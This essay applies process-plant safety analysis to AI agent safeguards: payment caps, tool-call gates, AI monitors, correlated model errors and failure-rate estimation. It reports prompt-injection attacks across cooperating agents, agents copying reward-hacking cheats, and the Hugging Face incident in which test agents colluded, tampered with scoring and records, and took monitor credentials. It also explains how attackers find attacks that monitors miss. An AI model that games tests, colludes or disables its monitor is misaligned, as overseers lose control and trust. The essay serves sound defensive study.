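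Harm can also build up from steps that are harmless alone. An agent might look up a stranger's address, car registration and gym timetable, all on public pages, and so give a stalker what he needs to find that person. A safeguard can keep a record of earlier steps. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes one for robots that checks recent actions and makes the robot replan if it detects a growing hazard. But someone still has to foresee which combinations of steps are dangerous.

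A safeguard for an AI agent also has less time to act. The tank takes ten minutes to fill from the trip point to the rim, whereas one command can delete a database in under a second. A safeguard that waited to detect damage would be too late, so an agent needs one that sits between it and its tools and checks each action before it happens. Researchers call this a gate or guardrail. Plant engineers would recognise it as an interlock, like the one that held the reactor valve shut at the Formosa plant.

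In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out mathematically which rules a gate can enforce without ever blocking a permitted action. The agent must break the rule at a definite moment, and the gate must be able to detect this from what has happened so far. A daily cap on transfers meets this condition. A rule that the agent must eventually confirm every payment does not, because a missing confirmation might still come later. An owner can often substitute a stricter rule, such as forbidding a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first.

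The rule must also depend on facts the gate can check. "Never email personal data to an outsider" applies at a definite moment, but a program has to determine whether the text contains personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Instructions for coding agents give a rough idea of how many rules equipment can check. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules about what an agent must or must not do. About 17 per cent concern only reasoning, communication or style, which the operating system cannot observe. Another 38 per cent require reading what is in a file. The operating system can directly enforce the remaining 45 per cent, which concern events such as running a command, or the order of several events. Most of the observable rules need translation first, because a rule such as "run the test suite"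 doesn't name a command. Many of the rules are about tidy work, so the shares could be quite different for rules meant to prevent serious harms.

### A payment limit

Suppose a company gives an agent a bank account, and the bank refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $5,000. The measured quantity is the sum of the day's payments, the final element is the bank's payment system, and the safe state is one in which no more money leaves the account. The agent cannot raise the limit, because only a named director can ask the bank to change it.

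If the agent starts paying a fraudster and nobody notices for three days, the company loses at most 3 × $5,000 = $15,000 through these payments. This calculation assumes that the bank's own system works, but it doesn't require knowing why the agent went wrong or how likely that was.

The tank's trip makes an overflow less likely. The payment limit doesn't prevent the first $5,000 of loss, but it makes the loss smaller, much as a wall around the tank contains a spill.

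The details of the cap matter as much as the details at the tank. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $5,000 just before midnight and $5,000 just after. If nobody notices for 72 hours, that period can include parts of four dates, and the agent can spend $20,000. Limiting the total in every 24-hour period prevents this. In Ray's example, the cap applies to each recipient separately. If that cap were $5,000, the agent could pay forty recipients a total of $200,000 in a day, so the account needs its own cap as well.

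A daily limit also doesn't latch, because payments can start again the next day. If the first refused payment froze the account until a person reset it, an agent that kept trying to overspend could lose at most $5,000, even if nobody checked the account for weeks. But an agent that paid out $4,900 a day would never trigger the freeze and would lose $147,000 in a 30-day month, so the owner also needs a monthly limit.

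None of these limits covers the contracts the agent signs. If it signs a three-year lease at $20,000 a month, the company owes $720,000 before any payment reaches the bank. If the bank then refuses to pay the rent, the lease still stands and the company may also owe a penalty. The company could deny the agent authority to sign anything and tell its suppliers so, but an email that accepts an offer might still bind the company, and no bank or firewall can reliably distinguish acceptance from polite interest.

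### Simple controllers that take over

Aircraft designers have long had a related problem, because an aeroplane in flight cannot stop. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A separate monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while the machine can still recover.

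For a moving machine, engineers can calculate when to switch from learned software to a simpler controller. Suppose learned software drives a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and a simple brake controller can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The robot needs 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If switching takes a tenth of a second, the robot travels another 0.2 metres, so the switch has to start at least 2.2 metres from the obstacle. The robot then stops in time whatever the learned software commands, provided the distance sensor and the brakes work.

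Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International has published a practice for it, F3269, for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully. A well-known similar system is the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which overrides a human pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot, who may have blacked out, has not pulled up in time, it rolls the wings level, climbs, then returns control. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment because pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

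An agent that moves a machine can have this kind of protection, but office work lacks two things it requires. No equation predicts how close a negotiation is to disaster, so nobody can calculate when a fallback should take over, and no simple, verified program can continue the negotiation. However, the fallback only has to reach a safe state, not finish the job. For payments, a program that refuses every request is enough.

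### Rules on tool calls

Most recent designs for agents work on tool calls, the requests an agent makes for other software to do something, such as run a program or send an email. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about these calls. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, before a household robot pours a liquid, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant, and stops the robot if it is not.

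The rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions that the robot agent carried out from up to 79 per cent, depending on the type of hazard, to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that the rules worked as intended, but not that they would catch a hazard nobody had listed. Two of the possible responses also fall short of a trip, because one leaves the decision to the user and the other has the model reconsider.

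Having a language model write the rules saves work but introduces other errors. In one test, rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87 per cent of the risky code. They missed some cases because o1 protected only the files named in its examples. When o1 wrote rules for the robot, it turned a vague instruction about spills into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

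*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which adapts general rules to the robot's surroundings. A separate language model receives rules such as "do not harm humans" and a map of what the robot has detected, and turns the rules into precise logical constraints. The model is not given the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against the constraints. If the robot has detected a person in a corridor, for example, the constraints forbid driving into that person.

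Attackers' prompts made the unguarded robot planner adopt unsafe plans in 92.3 per cent of simulated trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3 per cent, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks, though there were only ten. When the attackers could see how the guardrail worked and adapt, 5.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. The program always enforces the constraints it receives, so the failures came from constraints the language model got wrong, for example by not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. The map must also be accurate, just as the tank's trip needs a working level sensor.

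CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program of steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. An injected instruction can therefore change a summary or affect which of the program's steps run, but it cannot add a step.

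*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In the paper's example, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. A second agent put a summary into its request to a third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to the attacker. The paper's extension, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately.

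In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with it and never with the extension. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

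Several other designs from 2026 enforce rules at different points. *Sapien* (2026) has a language model write a policy for each task before the agent starts, then blocks any tool call the policy doesn't allow. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In simulated customer-service work, agents without LEANGUARD made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, none of which were executed. But it cannot determine what some tools will do, including shell commands, which can run almost any program.

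Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane addresses that gap by enforcing rules in the operating system. If an agent writes a script that saves untested code, a check on tool calls may detect only "run script", but a check in the operating system detects the save command itself. In 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane cut unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. It does not cover harm an agent does purely through conversation.

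Ray tested two gates that had to use a language model as a judge. The stricter one cut successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent, but it blocked 78 per cent of all tool calls. Blocking a call also changed what the agent did next. In a matched comparison of 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was in place. Repeated attempts also make a miss more likely. If a judge misses 1 per cent of violations at random, an agent that attempts 100 has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting at least one through.

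The table sets the protection beside the work that agents still completed. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Design | Unsafe actions or successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | Up to 79% → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues | 92.3% → 2.3% | 100% → 100% |
| CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% → 0.2% | Down 21.6 points, in a separate test |
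| Multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% → 0% | Down 24.8 points, in a separate test |
| *LEANGUARD*, with reasons for each refusal | At least 33 forbidden calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| Strict judge, Ray | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% |
| Lenient judge, Ray | 4.7% → 3.2% | 25.4% → 24.3% |

### Three layers for one agent

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single gate can be enough, because the facts it needs become available at different times. Its example is a care robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms.

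The first layer compares the plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules before the robot uses its sensors. The second uses sensor data to check whether someone has approved the robot for its current situation, and blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third, which has all the parts of a trip, controls speed and force continuously and halts the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

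Unlike the layers in a LOPA, each of the robot's layers guards against a different danger, so all three have to work, and a better speed limiter cannot make up for a bad plan. If each layer works 99 per cent of the time, the robot is safe at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97 per cent of the time. At the tank, the operator and the trip both guard against the same overflow, so it happens only if both fail. Three independent layers guarding against one danger, each as reliable as the robot's, would all fail only once in a million times.

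The argument is convincing for a robot that takes spoken instructions in a changing building. It is weaker as a general requirement, since an agent that only makes payments has no speed or force to control. Bensalem and colleagues also accept that nobody yet has the probabilities needed to apply their formulas.

### Where an agent can safely stop

Closing the tank's inlet valve is safe at any moment, but many of an agent's tasks have moments when stopping does harm. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records to a new database, deleting each old record as it goes, and a safeguard cuts off its access after 600,000. Neither database is complete, and the company may be unable to serve any customer reliably.

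The remedy is to design the task so that it can be stopped safely. The agent first copies all the records, and a separate program compares the two databases. The company then switches to the new database in a single step and deletes the old records a month later. If the agent loses access at any point before the switch, the old database is still complete and in use. Customers may add records during the copying, so the design must also include a way to copy those.

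A robot holding a 20-kilogram load has a similar problem. Cutting power may drop the load unless brakes engage, and holding it in the air may be dangerous if someone is underneath. A good exit might be to lower the load onto the nearest clear surface, or to hold still if a person is too close. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises companies to define approved exits for such actions, test them by withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random points, and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. Existing safety functions may already provide some of these exits, but they respond to faults and hazards, whereas a robot can lose its authorisation when nothing is wrong with it.

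Another approach for software is to allow only reversible actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that searches for a complete sequence of steps to reverse each proposed change, and refuses the change if it finds none or scores the sequence too low. This suits bookings and database entries, but it would rule out some ordinary work, such as sending emails, because nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read. Another version of the gate asks the user to confirm irreversible actions, which makes the safeguard depend on a person again.

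Stopping the agent may not stop what it has started. It may have scheduled a program to run overnight, ordered goods or given work to other agents. Revoking its password leaves all of these in place, so the final element has to act on them too. Safe states can also conflict, as when several vessels vent to one flare at the same time and overload it. Freezing a company's bank account stops a fraud, but it also stops wages if the company pays its staff from that account.

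Engineers can define a tank's safe state in advance because the tank's task never changes. A general-purpose agent takes on tasks that nobody has analysed, so its owner would have to either limit it to tasks that have an approved plan for stopping safely or have someone approve such a plan before each new task begins. The agent could draft the plan, but if it also decided whether the plan was good enough, the safeguard would depend on the agent.

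### The cost in usefulness

The main objection is that a general-purpose agent is valuable because it can do things nobody listed in advance, and limits tight enough to prevent serious harm may forbid much of that work. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could meet every safety requirement by blocking all actions. Because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules, *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) measures how often an agent finishes a risky task safely as well as how often it breaks a rule.

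False alarms are also a bigger problem for an agent than for the tank. The tank's trip acts about once a century, while an agent's gate checks every call. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and the gate wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, it stops ten legitimate calls a day, and the agent's owner will soon want to bypass it.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) argues that fixed access controls and rule filters are not enough, and that safety should come from the agent's own reasoning about risk. Such reasoning could help with deception and bad advice, where a gate has no quantity to measure. But it can't replace a trip, because a trip has to work when the agent's reasoning has failed.

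There is some evidence that refusing an agent's actions can have little effect on task completion. With LEANGUARD, completion fell by only 1.8 points when the agent received a reason for each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell by 3.8 points when refusals came without reasons. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks can raise the completion rate, because they stop the agent from making a wrong change to a database that it could not repair later. This is plausible for customer service, where the rules are part of the job. It is less likely where the rule forbids the quickest way to do what the user wants.

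How much usefulness an agent loses also depends on how many actions the limits cover. An agent's owner need not put a trip on every action, just as plants don't put one on every valve. A coding agent can work freely on a copy of a company's software if it cannot change the version customers use. The agent loses little usefulness, although someone else has to approve and install its work.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying agents in grades, as aviation does for its equipment. A general-purpose agent would need a separate grade for each tool, because it may draft a letter and operate a crane within the same hour. The crane could then have strict limits on speed and load that don't restrict what the agent writes.

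## Can an AI agent's safeguard be kept independent and given a failure rate?

Some safeguards have to judge whether an email is honest or whether a user really wanted a file deleted. A fixed limit can't make these judgements, so developers increasingly use a second AI model to check what the first one does. In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), such a monitor would earn credit only if it could still work after the agent had gone wrong and someone could justify a figure for its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

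### An AI model as a protection layer

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a monitor of this kind. The agent used to ask its user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, in which another Claude model reads a command before it runs and blocks it if it looks dangerous and the user has not authorised it. Some actions, including edits to files inside the project, skip this check.

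Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the monitor's input so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by number, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with human approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers approved 910 of these commands, which gives them a PFD of 0.86 in this test, though they might have been more careful with their own projects. The monitor missed 116, which gives it a PFD of 0.11. This is close to the 0.1 that engineers usually assume for an operator's response to an alarm.

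Requiring approval from both the testers and the monitor would have cut the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110, mainly because the testers caught so little. If their misses were independent, about 100 commands would be expected to get past both.

### What the monitor shares with the agent

An agent and its monitor can fail together for several reasons, most of which have a close equivalent in a plant.

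| What they share | How both can fail | Equivalent at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both misread the same kind of instruction | Two designers learn from the same faulty textbook |
| Developer | One mistake in training affects both models | One technician calibrates both sensors wrongly |
| Inputs | A false document misleads both | The control loop and the trip read the same gauge |
| Infrastructure | A fault or intruder on one server reaches both | Both controllers are on one unprotected network |

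A company can buy its monitor from another developer, restrict what the monitor reads and run it on separate computers. Training data is harder to separate. Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading models from different developers learned from much of the same text.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that a monitor can miss an agent's unauthorised actions because it makes the same misjudgement as the agent. An early version of the monitor missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, but 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The agent had presumably made much the same mistake, since it went ahead with the action. This resembles the stuck gauge that causes the tank to overfill and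 also stops the alarm from sounding. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two samples differ in other ways and the true rate for the real cases could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent get past both. If the second misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, 6 per cent get past both, and the pair reduces the risk by a factor of 17 instead of 100.

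Several studies have measured how similar models' errors are, mostly on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

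Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get a pair whose errors are more alike than those of two weaker models.

This 60 per cent covers only questions that both models got wrong so, unlike the 60 per cent in the example above, it isn't the chance that the second model fails when the first has failed.

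*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to that figure. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also judged each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

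The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. If each of two monitors misses a share p of dangerous actions and their misses have correlation ρ:

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The table applies this to monitors that each miss 10 per cent, using the range of correlations that Kohli found.

| Correlation | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Risk reduction factor |
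|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 0.16 (least similar pair) | 24% | 2.4% | 41 |
| 0.39 (average) | 45% | 4.5% | 22 |
| 0.60 (most similar pair) | 64% | 6.4% | 16 |

Adding more monitors would not help much. Kohli calculated that the nine models gave as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that adding similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. The comparable figure for people was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the set of questions. When failures are rare, the correlation between models roughly corresponds to the beta factor for duplicate equipment, which Hauge and colleagues put at 12 per cent for shutdown valves. On these figures, the correlation between language models is about three times the beta factor for valves.

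That comparison is rough because the models in Kohli's test were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, often on questions that people also disagree about. Nobody knows whether the same correlation applies to a monitor that rarely misses anything. It could be lower, or higher if the few remaining misses are cases that are hard for every model.

Similar errors also affect how one model judges another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others' answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company. The marker also rejected some right answers from more accurate models, because it would have got those questions wrong. A monitor weaker than its agent may therefore cause more spurious trips and also miss real dangers.

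### When one agent's failure causes others

A LOPA assumes that a failure of the protection doesn't create more demands. That is reasonable for tanks, because a stuck gauge on one tank doesn't make the next tank's gauge stick, but it is less reasonable for agents that read one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and submit it to a set of tests, one of which was faulty and failed correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

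Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was marked as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

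Suppose 100 agents share a record and a monitor misses 10 per cent of cheats. If 7 per cent of the agents cheat independently, the monitor misses 0.7 cheats on average. But if one miss leaves an accepted cheat in the record and 94 per cent of the other agents then cheat, the monitor misses about nine of those roughly 93 cheats. The monitor's PFD is still 10 per cent, but its first failure has increased the number of demands on it.

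A safeguard that blocks an agent's action should also keep that action out of other agents' view, because seeing a blocked attempt to cheat may lead them to cheat too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. After an agent had seen a cheat accepted, the cheating rate on a new problem was 70 per cent if the same conversation continued and 39 per cent if a new agent took over with the first one's notes. Without any earlier cheat, the rate was 32 per cent.

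Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a competitor did. The rates could also be very different in other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

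### When the agent can reach its safeguard

A failing pump does not affect the trip that protects against its failure. But people can disable a trip on purpose, as the attack on the Saudi plant's safety controllers showed, and an AI agent might do the same to finish a task.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents meant to be isolated had worked together. They had also tried to tamper with the automatic scoring of their tests and the records of their runs.

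The incident is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's normal safeguards work, because the company had reduced them for these tests (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the activity, but this is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, and METR's agreed scope did not include the effectiveness of safeguards.

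The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence of what a monitor needs besides good judgement. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, according to CyberScoop, but the run continued. In a plant, this would be an alarm without a trip. OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), whereas the tank's trip has ten minutes to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that eventually raised the alert.

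A monitor's PFD, unlike that of the tank's trip, also depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can switch its monitor off can raise the PFD to 1 for everything it does afterwards, however well the monitor performed in tests.

### Can anyone state a failure rate?

The rule for directly testing trip software also applies to a monitor. About 300 demands without a miss support a PFD of at most 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, and about 3,000 support a PFD of at most 0.001.

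The arithmetic is easy, but it is valid only if the test demands resemble the real ones. Anthropic's monitor shows how much the choice of demands matters. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the outside stress test in the last row of the table.

| Demands | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
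| Dangerous commands also shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, before and after Anthropic improved the monitor | – | 12%, then 7% |
| Ambiguous requests to change computer systems | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the monitor, so the demands explain only part of the variation. In the stress test, many risky changes were also file edits that bypassed the monitor. A PFD for the whole layer has to include such gaps. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents has a smaller gap, with less than 0.1 per cent of traffic outside its coverage, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If the gap were exactly 0.1 per cent and dangerous actions were equally common inside and outside it, the layer would have a PFD of 0.001 even if the monitor caught every dangerous action it checked.

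A test without any failures can also be less informative than it looks. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against agents with the monitor switched on. The testers used 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. If all 720 runs were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.4 per cent. If repeated runs nearly always end the same way, there are only 72 independent results, and the limit is about 4 per cent. Even without the monitor, only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded, so the test showed that the agents resisted these attacks but placed almost no demands on the monitor.

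Representative demands are scarce because agents seldom do something dangerous while somebody is recording and labelling it. A company that collected one real case a week would need almost six years to reach 300, and it would miss the cases that nobody noticed. A reader commenting on *How we monitor internal coding agents* makes this last point about OpenAI's monitor, which flagged everything that employees had reported. That result is reassuring about the reported cases, but it doesn't show whether the monitor catches the cases that nobody reports.

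Few models stay in use for six years. Bensalem and colleagues note that the failure rates have to be estimated again whenever a developer updates a model. For example, on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version of its monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

A partial solution is to keep old cases and run each new model on them, which might take hours instead of years. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar method that OpenAI uses to estimate how a new model will behave. It removes the old model's replies from past conversations and has the new model write its own. When the rate of a problem later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time.

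This method estimates how often the agent misbehaves, which corresponds to the demand rate, not the monitor's PFD. It also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At a million messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold would happen almost five times a day. Old conversations may also not reveal new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, and that OpenAI paused access to it.

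Attackers undermine the estimate more directly, because they choose the demands. If a monitor misses 7 per cent of attacks, an attacker who can test attacks on a copy will find one that works after about 14 attempts on average. If that attack works every time, the monitor's PFD against it is 1 until the developer finds out.

### Measuring the agent's reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring AI agents more the way engineers measure safety-critical equipment. Its 12 metrics cover whether an agent gets the same result each time, still works despite faults and reworded instructions, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

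Consistency differs from accuracy. One metric defines an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1 because its users can predict the result.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, and also tried reworded instructions and artificial faults in the agents' tools. Over two years of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible gains on the general tasks. However, the newest models broke far fewer safety rules.

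The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, which looks excellent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide such rare but serious failures.

These metrics would help an owner compare agents, but they can't supply the numbers for a LOPA because they describe the agent rather than its safeguard and the samples are small. Even if an agent completed all 130 customer service runs without a violation, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent, or 11 per cent if the five runs of each task always had the same result. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, and the language model they used to judge violations may have made some of the same mistakes as the agents.

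### How to make safeguards more independent

The most convincing remedy for tampering is to put the safeguard where the agent cannot reach it. After the July incident, the Cloud Security Alliance recommended fixed checks that every action must pass before it runs, because a model's arguments can't change the result. OpenAI is also isolating its test environments more strictly and restricting their internet access. Running an AI monitor on separate computers and never giving the agent its passwords also helps protect it from tampering. But the monitor may still share the agent's misjudgements, because isolating it doesn't change what it learned in training.

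Safeguards of different kinds address that problem better than several similar monitors. Anthropic's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, while OpenAI's also reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic argues that the two approaches complement each other. An agent may keep a harmful intention out of its reasoning but reveal it through its actions, or take harmless-looking steps while revealing the plan in its reasoning. This is plausible, but before multiplying the two miss rates, a developer would have to run both monitors on the same dangerous actions and count the actions that both miss.

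A fixed limit alongside a monitor is useful even without such a calculation. For example, the bank's $5,000 daily cap still holds if the agent and the monitor make the same mistake about a payment.

Hardware can enforce some limits of this kind. Suppose an agent normally sends 100 megabytes a day, and a separate device on the network cable cuts the connection once the day's total reaches one gigabyte. Copying out a customer database of 1,000 gigabytes would then take nearly three years, even if someone restored the connection every morning. Engineers could test the device like any other trip and estimate its PFD from field data, since its failure rate doesn't depend on which model the company uses. But a password fits in a few bytes, so the device would not stop the agent from sending one. Cutting the connection also has to be safe for whatever task the agent is doing.

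Outside assessors can find mistakes that a developer's own staff and models share. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests as protection against such blind spots. However, the assessors' independence is limited because the developer must give them access. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published.

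METR had more freedom in the July investigation. It took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information but agreed to let METR describe the terms of its access. METR still acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the report, though it stands by the conclusions. For future incidents, it wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
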